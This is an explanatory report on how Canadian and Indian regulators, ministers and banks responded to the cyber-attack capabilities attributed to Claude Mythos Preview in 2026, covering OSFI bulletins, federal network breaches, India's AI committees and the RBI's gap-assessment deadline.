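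As ministers had described them, the bills that followed had more to do with the Tumbler Ridge half of Solomon's April meeting than with a model that can break into computer networks. Solomon was leading an update of the privacy law for private companies, and Culture Minister Marc Miller was responsible for a bill on online harms that would cover AI chatbots. Solomon said the legislation would first and foremost protect children, privacy and personal data. DLA Piper noted in June that the government had just introduced the online safety bill, C-34.

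Canada's later steps on frontier AI were mostly diplomatic. Solomon convened ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September, and Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations three days later. On 13 October, Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says the two countries will regularly exchange information on frontier models and how to test them. They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

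This agreement could be useful to Canada, because Britain had tested Mythos Preview months before the Cyber Centre's access became public. The public may not learn much from it, though, because the two governments plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels. Later that month, *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (Privy Council Office, 2026), the country's first national security policy in over 20 years, listed frontier AI alongside great-power rivalry, climate change and pandemics among the challenges Canada must withstand.

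### Intrusions into federal networks

On 30 November the government disclosed that over several weeks it had detected intruders in its networks who appeared to be using AI-enabled tools. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) added that other organisations in Canada and abroad had detected similar incidents. Departments might have to take some public websites and services offline while they installed patches.

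The next day the government said one breach, of the export controls system at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, had affected 125,000 documents and about 4,600 people and organisations. The Canadian Armed Forces' recruitment site also went offline as a precaution, but the Cyber Centre said no data was lost there and it knew of no other compromised information. Carney told reporters on 3 December that the cyber threat had "changed quite dramatically over the last six months", according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). He still described Canada's defences as very strong.

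The breach weakens Solomon's April assurance, though it does not refute what he said about Mythos. The government has not named the tools the attackers used, and by November many models had abilities comparable to Mythos's. It also has not explained how the attackers got into the export system or whether the Cyber Centre had ever checked that system with Mythos. The Treasury Board Secretariat said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities in such attacks are well known and that AI mainly helps attackers find and use them faster. If that was true of the export system, ordinary measures such as prompt patching, which the Cyber Centre had urged on everyone else in June, might have prevented the breach.

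## What did Canada's regulators tell the banks?

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, warned them about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and suggested ways to prepare, but did not change its rules. It based its advice on guidelines it had issued between 2022 and 2024. By October OSFI was considering minimum standards for how banks use AI, though it had not yet drafted any.

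### The meeting on 10 April

Banks and officials first discussed the model together on Friday 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement, at a meeting of the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group. The Bank of Canada leads the group, a partnership of public bodies and financial firms. It created the group years before Mythos to replace a programme that had no mandate to coordinate the sector's response to cyber attacks (Bank of Canada, 2019).

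The Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* page lists the group's members, including the six largest banks and Desjardins, a big Quebec cooperative. Payments Canada, Interac and TMX Group, which owns the Toronto Stock Exchange, represent the systems that move money and securities. Eight public authorities are also members, including OSFI, the finance department and CSE, the Cyber Centre's parent agency.

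In normal times the group runs crisis simulations. When an incident threatens the whole financial system, it coordinates the response so that members share information, contain the damage together and give the public a consistent account. Members can also ask for a "situational awareness" meeting when there is no such incident.

The April meeting seems to have been of this last kind. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that executives shared information and views, and that the meeting was not about any active or imminent threat, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk*.

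The participants disclosed little else. A Bank of Canada spokesperson said only that the bank was aware of the issue and took cybersecurity seriously, and the finance minister's office confirmed the meeting had taken place. The Canadian Bankers Association, the industry's lobby group, did not comment on the model or the meeting, but said banks managed AI risks through long-standing regulatory requirements and internal frameworks.

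OSFI said a little more. It said it was talking to institutions to raise awareness and assess what the model could mean for the financial system, and that it would share threat information in coordination with the Cyber Centre. But it did not plan "short-term changes to its existing guidelines".

### Macklem, Champagne and Vingoe

The following week, the Bank of Canada's governor, Tiff Macklem, and the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, were in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank. War in the Middle East and an energy shock dominated the talks, but Mythos added "a layer of dread", according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026).

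Macklem told reporters on 17 April that he didn't think anybody knew the full implications of Mythos yet. He said that it was not a one-off, and that regulators and firms needed a lasting way to manage such risks, according to Narcity's *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks*. He was more cautious than Solomon, who had expressed confidence a few days earlier.

Champagne called Mythos a "test case" for how governments prepare for new technologies. He also compared it with the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route at the centre of the energy crisis. He said everyone knew the strait's location and size, whereas Mythos was "the unknown, unknown". The quotation comes from an article reposted by Rawabet Center as *What people in power think the impact of the Iran war will be*.

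Both men were also trying to learn from the Americans. Macklem had spoken to Powell at the Federal Reserve, and he said Champagne had been speaking with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Wealth Professional's *Canadian regulators weigh ‘whole of government’ fix for mythos AI risk* reports that the Resiliency Group had already met twice that month, and that people in the financial sector said officials wanted the Bank of Canada and OSFI to take the lead.

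The most ambitious proposal came from a securities regulator, Grant Vingoe, chief executive of the Ontario Securities Commission, which oversees Canada's largest capital market. He told a Bloomberg conference on 22 April that models like Mythos could require a "whole of government" approach instead of oversight by a collection of agencies, according to *AI might need ‘bespoke’ regulations* (Brownell, 2026). The commission had until then applied the same rules to the same activities and risks, whatever technology a firm used, but Vingoe now wondered whether AI needed its own "bespoke" regime.

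In giving his reasons, Vingoe talked mainly about AI taking over pricing investments and managing assets, and about a future in which "whole areas of work might disappear". These reasons had less to do with hacking than the timing suggests. A regime designed for that problem would do little to help a bank patch its servers, and he did not say what the regime should contain.

### OSFI's April bulletin

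On 29 April OSFI emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of banks and insurers. The email referred to a bulletin of "sound practices", almost certainly OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which is dated April 2026 and is now on its website. OSFI used Claude Mythos Preview as its example of a model that can find vulnerabilities, chain them together and write exploits "at machine speed". It expected the problem to last and asked institutions to revisit their usual assumptions about risk.

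OSFI cited no tests of its own and relied on much the same public evidence as everyone else. Its list of related documents included AISI's April evaluation and an advisory from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which financial firms share information about threats.

The advice has four parts:

| Part of the bulletin | What worried OSFI | Examples of suggested measures | Existing guidelines |
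|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Threats may change too fast for boards and managers to oversee | Tell boards promptly how faster attacks affect the bank's defences; limit what AI systems may do on their own | B-13, E-21 |
| Defence | Attackers could exploit many institutions almost at once if these rely on fixed patch cycles | Test and install patches faster; keep an up-to-date inventory of technology; isolate systems that cannot be patched immediately | B-13 |
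| Detection and response | Institutions that do not use AI for defence may fall behind attackers | Use AI to notice unusual behaviour and sort alerts; rehearse AI-assisted attacks | B-13 |
| Resilience | Constant updates can cause outages, and suppliers may struggle to keep services running | Simplify the approval of changes; test backups under realistic conditions; monitor suppliers | E-21, B-10 |

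Guideline B-13, from 2022, covers technology and cyber risk. B-10, from 2023, covers risks from suppliers and other outside firms, and E-21, from 2024, covers a bank's ability to keep operating through disruption. The guidelines set out what OSFI expects, and its supervisors can hold institutions to them, though they are not laws.

Banks had to meet OSFI's existing guidelines, and the new measures it listed were suggestions for how to do so. OSFI wrote that it "expects" institutions to make sure their governance deals with new threats, and tied this to principles in guidelines B-13 and E-21. It also wrote that they "should" consider whether their main controls still work fast enough. But it introduced every list of specific measures with the words "institutions can consider".

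Under B-13, OSFI already expected banks to deal with vulnerabilities in a timely way, and in the bulletin it warned that fixed patch cycles might now be too slow. It did not specify how quickly banks should patch or ask them to report what they had changed. The European Central Bank, by contrast, gave its banks a deadline. Still, if a Canadian bank patched monthly and an attacker got in through a flaw whose patch had been available for three weeks, the bank would find it hard to persuade OSFI that its schedule had been reasonable.

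The hardest trade-off in the bulletin, as in the Cyber Centre's advice, is that patching faster raises the risk of outages. Faster testing, good backups and isolating vulnerable systems would ease this trade-off but not remove it. OSFI left each institution to decide how much outage risk to accept to patch sooner.

The bulletin is easy to confuse with the Cyber Centre's guidance, ITSAP.10.050, which has the same main title. *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, attributes that guidance to OSFI, but OSFI's bulletin lists it as a Cyber Centre document. The difference matters to a bank because OSFI, unlike the Cyber Centre, supervises banks.

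### How the email became public

Canadians outside the industry learned of the email in July, after Reuters obtained documents through an access-to-information request. *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026) quoted OSFI's warning that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The government had blacked out other parts of the email.

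On Monday 13 July, OSFI published a second bulletin, on generative and agentic AI. Reuters had sent OSFI questions the week before, and Balu's story appeared in Insurance Journal the day after. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* called the sequencing "not subtle". The questions may well have affected when OSFI published the bulletin, but they are less likely to be why OSFI wrote it, since it is long, covers mostly different topics and refers to individual principles in several guidelines.

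The April bulletin dealt mainly with attackers who use AI. In July OSFI turned to banks' own use of AI, including agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. An agent with too much access could delete or leak data, or an attacker could trick it into doing so. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests giving each agent its own identity, only the access it needs and login credentials that soon expire. It also suggests that banks keep a manual way to do important work in case an AI service fails, and require suppliers to disclose how they use AI.

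In one suggestion that directly concerned the Mythos problem, OSFI proposed that banks use AI, "including advanced frontier models", to decide which flaws to fix first and to patch them faster. This time OSFI did not name a model, and it again described the measures as ones that institutions "can consider". McCarthy Tétrault read the bulletin as applying OSFI's existing guidelines to AI and advised banks to check whether their current controls covered the new risks.

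### Technology-neutral, with one name

OSFI told Reuters that it took a "technology-neutral, risk-focused approach" and was concerned with how institutions managed the risks of using a technology, not with the technology itself. The Next Web found this hard to reconcile with an email that named one company's product, since regulators usually refer to "emerging technologies" without naming them.

The two are compatible, though. OSFI regulates Canadian banks and insurers but has no authority over what Anthropic releases. It named Mythos as an example, and almost all its advice would apply equally to an attack using a model from OpenAI or Moonshot AI. By naming Mythos, OSFI did tell busy executives why an old subject had become urgent, but the reference dated quickly because GPT-5.5 had similar abilities within weeks. OSFI left model names out of its second bulletin, in July, which made it less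 likely to go out of date.

### Which Canadian banks had the model?

No Canadian bank appears to have confirmed publicly that it has had access to Mythos. Among their American competitors, JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Bank of America were soon using or testing the model too, Wealth Professional reported. On 14 April the Globe and Mail columnist Andrew Willis wrote that Anthropic seemed to have overlooked Canadian firms. Stockwatch summarized his column under the headline *Globe says RBC, rivals should seek access to Mythos* (2026).

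Some banks may have received access when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, but neither the company nor the Canadian government would identify the other Canadian participants. It was still unclear which banks, if any, were using Mythos when Reuters asked in July. Some banks referred the question to the Canadian Bankers Association, which did not answer it and said instead that its members had invested heavily in protecting the financial system and complied with OSFI's requirements.

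Bruce Ross heads the AI group at Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank. He said in June that attack methods could now emerge as soon as someone identified a vulnerability, and that the industry was responding by "building our own AI defences", according to the Reuters story carried by GDN Online. He did not say which models the bank used. Access to Mythos mattered less by then because banks could buy GPT-5.5, though Canadian banks had missed the early start their American rivals had.

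### A possible safety code

In the autumn OSFI moved from a largely hands-off approach towards minimum standards for how banks use AI, according to Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*. On 7 October its head, Peter Routledge, told a conference in Toronto that OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions. He gave Mythos and other frontier models as a reason, along with AI agents that work with little human oversight. "That's frightening", he told reporters.

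Routledge thought Canadian banks were generally prepared, but some were further ahead than others. A minimum level of resilience would reduce the chance that one weak institution endangers the rest, but suggestions that each bank "can consider" do not guarantee that minimum. OSFI had no draft or approved timetable for the plan, and consultation might begin in spring 2027. Routledge also wanted to hire more AI specialists while federal agencies were under pressure to limit staff.

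Some of the groundwork predates Mythos. Routledge said the code would probably build on OSFI's forum with the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body, and the financial industry. The forum held four workshops in 2025 and published its report on 23 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, according to Fasken's *Adopting AI in Financial Services* (2026). OSFI had also finished E-23, a guideline on the risks of the models that banks use, including AI. Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use* reports that it was published on 11 September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. E-23 deals more with errors and misuse in a bank's own models than with attacks that use someone else's.

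The day after Routledge's speech, OSFI (2026) released its autumn risk update, which focused on frontier AI. In the spring, OSFI's top risks had been mortgages and other lending secured by property, financial firms outside the banking system, and access to funding. Cyber risk and AI appeared only among other areas where OSFI said "substantial work continues". By October it was warning that frontier AI could amplify cyber, technology, supplier and reputational risks, and that institutions needed stronger governance, controls and testing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

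Neither the speech nor the update introduced a new requirement. Since August, OSFI does not seem to have announced any penalty or order against a bank over its preparations for frontier AI, although supervisors usually deal with individual banks in private.

*Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks* (Chouiekh, 2026) says the chief executives of four of the six largest banks discussed cyber threats in results calls reported on 4 December. Scotiabank expects to spend nearly C$6 billion on technology in its 2027 financial year, with 10 to 15% (roughly C$600 million to C$900 million) going to cybersecurity and preparedness. Spending in that area is growing faster than the technology budget as a whole. CIBC would not give a figure. It is unclear how much Mythos contributed to the banks' concerns or spending, since by December they also had to consider newer models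 and warnings that AI might weaken current encryption.

Scotiabank's chief executive, Scott Thomson, saw an advantage in Canada's concentrated banking sector, because its few large banks have ample resources and often discuss security with each other. But a successful attack on one of them would affect a large share of the country's customers. Thomson was more worried about financial companies that bank regulators do not supervise. RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, pointed to weaknesses at outside partners. He said the bank was auditing its service providers more closely and using advanced AI models to find and fix security problems.

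## Did India set up its AI committees because of Mythos?

India probably did not set up its AI committees because of Mythos. Its IT ministry created two committees on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but the government had published plans for such bodies months earlier, and the orders creating them do not mention the model. Mythos seems to have mattered more in the debate that followed. An unnamed official soon cited it as one reason for stricter regulation, and by July the ministry was planning to draft a law on AI. It had not published a draft by early December.

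### Who sits on the committees

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) consists of ministers and senior officials who coordinate AI policy across the government. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises the group. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created both with two short memoranda, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) and *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026).

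| | AIGEG | TPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten members | Six members |
| Chair | Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT | S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary (its top civil servant) |
| Other members | The junior IT minister; the principal scientific adviser; the chief economic adviser; the head of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank; the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology; a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat; Krishnan, as convener | Professors from two Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), B. Ravindran of Madras and Rajat Moona of Gandhinagar; representatives of the industry bodies Nasscom (software), MAIT (hardware) and DSCI (data security) |
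| Main tasks | Coordinate policy, issue guidelines, study risks and gaps in the law, plan for the effects on jobs | Brief AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, policy abroad and diplomacy |

AIGEG's strongest power is to issue guidelines "to ensure that firms are held accountable" under Indian law. Its memorandum sets no budget or deadlines and does not let it fine a company, demand a model for testing or overrule another ministry. TPEC can only advise. According to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), the ministry similarly said that AIGEG sets the strategic direction and TPEC turns technical questions into advice that the group can use.

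### Deploy, pilot or defer

One of AIGEG's nine tasks is to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The memorandum bases the choice on readiness, meaning whether the necessary data, skills and legal framework are in place and whether workers can adjust.

A state government might want software that helps rural clinics read X-rays. If the data exists but nobody knows who is liable for a missed tumour, a pilot would make sense. Software that replaces call-centre staff might already work well and raise few legal problems, yet AIGEG could defer it because too many people would lose their jobs at once. The memorandum does not explain what effect a classification has, and it does not require private companies to wait.

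Two more of the nine tasks deal with jobs. AIGEG is to draw up a ten-year plan for the use of AI, including which jobs AI will affect, where in the country the effects will be concentrated, and how far AI will replace workers or help them. It must also assess the effects on the labour market in advance and plan how workers will move to other jobs. These plans must account for informal work and for differences in skills and regions.

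Officials expected this part of the mandate to affect AIGEG's work. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that AIGEG would prioritise retraining and consult on which jobs were at risk. It would also direct most funding to a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

This has little to do with software that breaks into computers. The four parts of readiness do not include whether criminals could misuse a tool, so a model like Mythos could in principle satisfy all four.

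### Plans from before Mythos

Both committees originated in the India AI Governance Guidelines, a set of non-binding recommendations. In July 2025, MeitY appointed a committee to draft the guidelines, and it released them on 5 November, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Some accounts date them to February 2026, when the government presented them at its AI Impact Summit, but even that was two months before Anthropic's announcement.

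A government summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), shows that the memoranda closely followed this plan. The drafters recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it, and listed setting up both among the short-term steps. TPEC kept its proposed name.

The "Economic" in AIGEG's name, and much of its work on jobs, probably come from the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy. The January 2026 edition proposed an AI Economic Council. Business Standard (2026) reported that the council would coordinate the use of AI with changes in education and training, and that protecting jobs would be one of its guiding principles.

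The wording is similar too. Outlook Business' *Economic Survey 2025-26 Proposes Creation of AI Economic Council* quotes passages on jobs that AI will automate or "augment", differences in workers' skills, and matching AI adoption to institutions' readiness. All three ideas reappear in AIGEG's tasks. The economists wanted the council to work separately from the bodies governing AI, but the government seems to have combined the two proposals.

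The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26* also helps explain the "defer" category. According to The Pioneer's *AI Economic Council to calibrate adoption pace*, the Survey considered it one of the council's most urgent responsibilities to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption", because replacing workers too quickly could destabilise a country with so much labour. The Survey argues from past waves of automation that new technology tends to help workers at first and replace them only later. If that is true of AI, the government has some time to prepare.

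The official explanation matches this history. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, published on the government's AI portal, cites the Guidelines and the Economic Survey as the basis for AIGEG. Both memoranda also carry a 2023 file number, though this may only reflect when the ministry opened its file on AI.

AIGEG would also be an odd response to a hacking model. Its listed tasks include studying "emerging risks" in general, but not cyber attacks specifically. CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyber incidents, has no seat on it, although the National Security Council Secretariat does. The Guidelines had already listed AI-enabled cyber attacks and threats to critical infrastructure among the risks of AI before April. India's direct response to Mythos came mainly from the finance minister, who met the banks, and from the Reserve Bank of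 India (RBI), which made demands of them.

Mythos may still have affected the timing. The government signed the memoranda within a week of Anthropic's announcement, after having had the recommendation for five months. But no official appears to have said that the model hurried the decision, and April was a reasonable date for something recommended as a short-term step.

### The report behind the claim

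The idea that India created the committees because of Mythos seems to come from an April report in the business newspaper Mint, which the trade site Communications Today republished as *India weighs stricter regulatory framework for artificial intelligence*. In the report, two unnamed senior officials said they expected the new committees' recommendations to differ significantly from the "light-touch" Guidelines.

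The second official gave two reasons for wanting tighter oversight. One was a pair of controversies over explicit images generated by Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X. The other was the arrival of advanced models such as Mythos, whose capabilities could put "various critical sectors at risk", including finance and energy. The official said the government was keeping all options open, including an AI law covering every sector.

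This is evidence that Mythos made at least one senior official more willing to regulate. It does not show that the model led to the committees, because the official was explaining the case for stricter rules, not why the ministry had set up AIGEG or TPEC. The first official gave a more general reason for the change, which was that AI was evolving rapidly. The ministry did not answer Mint's questions.

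Mythos also reached the committees' agenda through DSCI, which has a seat on TPEC. Vinayak Godse, who heads DSCI, told Mint that much of India's digital infrastructure could be vulnerable to the "unprecedented cyber attack capabilities" of such models. He pointed out that other models, including open-source ones, could also find and exploit flaws, and wanted India to plan for the next two to three years as well as for the immediate threat.

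Mythos and the Grok scandals probably made regulation seem more urgent, but the government had already planned the committees. The two officials told Mint that neither committee had a schedule for its first report, which makes it unlikely that they were an emergency response.

### Too little power, too few seats?

AIGEG's critics mostly accepted that India needed such a body, but complained that it was too weak and its membership too narrow. In ThePrint's *India’s AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), a retired senior civil servant from Punjab argued that "coordination is not the same as command" and that AIGEG could not, for instance, make a reluctant ministry change its training programmes or stop a government purchase of AI that would eliminate jobs. The writer proposed a Supreme AI Council chaired by the prime minister, with AIGEG carrying out its decisions.

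The essay understates AIGEG's standing when it calls the convener a "Joint Secretary-level official". Krishnan is a full secretary, and the chair is a cabinet minister. The essay's main point still holds, because a minister for IT cannot give orders to the defence or education ministries. But the secretaries of three other departments belong to the group, and an agreement they helped make may be easier to carry out than an order from above.

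The writer also objected that the defence and education ministries had no seats. The education ministry's absence is hard to reconcile with a mandate so concerned with retraining. The memorandum also doesn't list the labour ministry or any trade union, so nobody on AIGEG specifically represents workers.

The sectoral regulators also have no seat on AIGEG. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a monthly column on digital policy, Nadkarni lists the RBI, the securities regulator SEBI, the telecoms and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board among those left out. Their absence matters most for a threat like Mythos. If attackers used such a model against Indian banks, the RBI, unlike AIGEG, would know which banks were exposed and could order them to act.

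The government's summary of the Guidelines suggests a reason for leaving regulators off AIGEG, since it gives the group the job of coordination and leaves enforcement in each sector to that sector's regulator. AIGEG's memorandum explicitly includes regulators among the bodies whose policies the group coordinates. Leaving them off may also protect their independence from ministers. But the memorandum gives regulators no regular way to influence decisions they may later have to apply.

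The criticism that industry and academics are excluded is weaker. They have no seats on AIGEG, but five of TPEC's six members come from universities or industry bodies. The essay in ThePrint argues that occasional consultation cannot replace permanent membership, but it does not mention TPEC, which Digital India (2026), a government site, describes as a "standing" body. Other companies can also lobby AIGEG. ACT, an industry association, gave AIGEG its views on the mandate in a letter of 16 July, *Perspectives of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026).

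TPEC's expertise is narrow, though. Both academics come from engineering institutes, and the other three outside members represent industry. The committee has no independent economist or lawyer and no one from a consumer group, although it advises on gaps in the law and AIGEG's work includes the labour market. Krishnan chairs TPEC and convenes AIGEG, so the outside experts have no chair of their own to present their views to ministers.

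### From existing laws to a new one

When Anthropic announced Mythos, India regulated AI mainly through the Information Technology Act of 2000, the rules made under it and its data-protection law. The government had told the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025 that it did not need a single AI law at that stage, EconoTimes reported. The Guidelines likewise list "innovation over restraint" among their principles, advise against licences and compulsory approvals unless these prove necessary, and leave new laws for the long term.

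This position was under strain before April. After users generated obscene images of women without their consent, MeitY signalled that a dedicated AI law was possible, according to Policy Circle's *Grok episode*. *Grok episode* opposed the idea and called for better enforcement of existing laws. In February the government chose to tighten the existing rules, giving platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content that a court or competent authority had flagged.

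By late April, Aryan reported, officials expected AIGEG to push for something broader, a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, with clear limits on what the tools may do. It would also include regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision. An official said AI posed different challenges from the internet companies India already had rules for.

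Even if Mythos helped persuade Indian officials that they needed an AI law, that law would not necessarily protect India from Mythos. Like a Canadian AI law, it would do little about an attacker abroad who uses a foreign model.

Vaishnaw made the change public on 11 June, when he told the Press Trust of India that India needed a new law for AI because the world of AI was "very different from the world" in which Parliament had passed the IT Act. In the July edition of the column, Nadkarni (2026) thought this might become part of a revision of the IT Act that the government had been working on for some time. Vaishnaw's argument about the age of the law would have applied equally well before Mythos.

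Krishnan came closer to discussing hacking on 3 July, when he spoke to reporters at a cybersecurity industry event. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that he said existing law had been adequate for the first problems with AI, such as deepfakes, but added, "We may need to make a new law". His quoted remarks mention AI and cybersecurity together but don't name a particular model. He also said that his ministry could prepare a draft but that he could not say when a law would come out (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

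Six days later, on 9 July, Krishnan said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting. This was a more definite commitment, but he had still not settled the form of the law, what it would cover or how it would fit with existing legislation, as Nadkarni (2026) noted in August. The Guidelines had listed new laws as a long-term step, but within about eight months they had become a higher priority.

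The law might fill a gap that came up in Parliament that summer. Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, asked whether chatbots and other generative AI services count as "intermediaries" under the IT Act. Intermediaries, such as social media platforms, can avoid liability for what their users post. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the answer depended on the service and on what the AI system did. That leaves a company unsure whether it is liable when its own model, rather than a user, writes harmful text.

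Outside the government, commentators disagreed about whether India should change course. BasisPoint Insight's *Is India's Light Touch the Smartest Way to Govern AI?* defended the existing mix of voluntary guidelines and sectoral rules as a way to allow innovation while limiting risk. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, wanted a comprehensive law that would protect workers and make India more resilient to geopolitical pressure. They linked the government's change of mind partly to American restrictions on advanced AI models. This suggests that Anthropic's models played a more indirect role, because India had reason to worry about losing access to them as well as about attacks.

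### The missing consultation paper

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, which would form the basis for regulating AI. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that the consultation paper would cover safety, security and retraining. But he also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations". He had in mind a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal rules with technical safeguards.

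His main example of danger that day was deepfakes, which he called a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, also mentions cyber attacks, but only among the risks for which industry would have to take primary responsibility. On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said the risks of AI now justified a law. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain why the government had changed its mind since December 2025.

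The 30 days ended in early November without a paper. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the paper was still late. There was no sign of a published draft bill either.

So far, neither AIGEG nor TPEC appears to have released a report, guidelines or a list of AI uses to deploy, pilot or defer. They can draw on about 762 suggestions on where and how to use AI, which Krishnan said ministries sent in after the February summit. The committees may have advised the ministry privately on the consultation paper, but no published document shows what they contributed.

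No named official seems to have publicly given Mythos as a reason for the planned law. The clearest statement linking the two is still the one Mint's unnamed source made in April. Vaishnaw and Krishnan spoke instead of an outdated IT Act, deepfakes and new threats in general. By December the ministry was giving advances in AI as its reason for delaying the paper. The international worry by then was less about AI finding software flaws, the skill that had made Mythos famous, than about whether it could break encryption.

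## What did India tell its banks to do?

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and bank supervisor, told banks to assess how well they could withstand attacks that use AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview. By 30 June 2026, each bank's board had to approve the assessment and a dated plan for closing the gaps. Other Indian authorities mostly gave banks advice that spring. The government also spent months seeking access to Mythos, but no Indian authority appears to have confirmed having it by early December.

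### The meeting of 23 April

The RBI began by consulting the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England about Mythos in the two weeks before 22 April, according to Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). The RBI's preliminary view was that Mythos could speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, as regulators elsewhere had concluded.

On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the heads of India's commercial banks. Senior officials from the RBI, the national cyber response team CERT-In and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs payment systems the banks share, also attended.

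News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reports that Sitharaman "directed" banks to engage the best available cybersecurity professionals and specialist agencies. In softer terms, she advised banks to report suspicious activity to CERT-In immediately, advised the Indian Banks' Association, the industry's lobby group, to organise a joint response to attacks, and suggested that banks and CERT-In share threat information in real time.

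On 23 April, Sitharaman called the threat from the latest model "unprecedented". The next day she said that the banking system had protected its customers so far, but that this record might not be enough against newer AI platforms (Asia Insurance Post's *Govt forms panel under SBI chief Setty to assess Mythos-related risks* (2026)). Outlook Money reported that on 25 April she told an audience at the securities regulator, SEBI, that "the tools of attack are evolving at high speed", and that one successful attack on a major exchange or large broker could disrupt markets across the country.

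She was warning of a possible attack, not reporting one. A senior finance ministry official told the Press Trust of India, in a story carried by TaxTMI, that Indian systems were secure so far and there was no need to worry unduly. The official cited no tests, so the assurance may have meant only that nobody had detected a break-in.

### The Setty panel

The government also set up a panel to assess the risks from Mythos and propose ways to reduce them, according to ThePrint's *Govt forms panel under SBI chief Setty to assess Mythos-related risks* (2026). Its head, C S Setty, chairs both State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, and the Indian Banks' Association. Sitharaman expected banks to spend the next few weeks working out what the threats were and where they needed to invest more.

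The panel does not appear to have published a report or a list of measures. It could help banks agree on a common approach, but Setty has no authority over rival banks. The RBI has that authority, and within days it gave banks more specific instructions.

### The RBI's deadline

On 27 April, the RBI sent commercial banks an advisory on "AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards", and it sent a version to payment companies on 1 June. *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), a summary by the consulting firm KPMG, divides the advisory into two parts.

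The first part covers attacks on banks. It tells them to:

- patch critical and exposed systems faster, and formally record and approve any exceptions
- keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology, including the components inside each piece of software
- assume that an intruder is already inside, and limit how far the intruder could move
- watch for AI-assisted attacks and rehearse their response
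- prepare staff for fake voices and videos that imitate colleagues or customers.

The second part covers the banks' own use of AI. For instance, banks should treat an AI agent with access to their systems like a privileged user, give it only the access it needs, and log everything it does.

A gap assessment compares such a list with what a bank does. A bank might find that it takes 20 days to patch the servers behind its mobile app, when an attacker could have an exploit within a day. The board would then approve a plan to shorten the delay, with a deadline and someone responsible. Kawale and Panda (2026) reported in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* that the RBI also wanted banks to run AI-led tests of their defences and identify existing vulnerabilities.

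Accounts differ on when the RBI set the deadline. The newsletter All About Fintech (2026) treats the assessment as a requirement of the advisory, which would have given banks about nine weeks. Nadkarni dates the directive to early June, which would have left them less than four weeks. The RBI may have added the deadline after sending the advisory.

The RBI called the document an advisory, but banks could hardly treat the assessment as optional, because the RBI had set a deadline and wanted board approval. Canada's OSFI had set no deadline.

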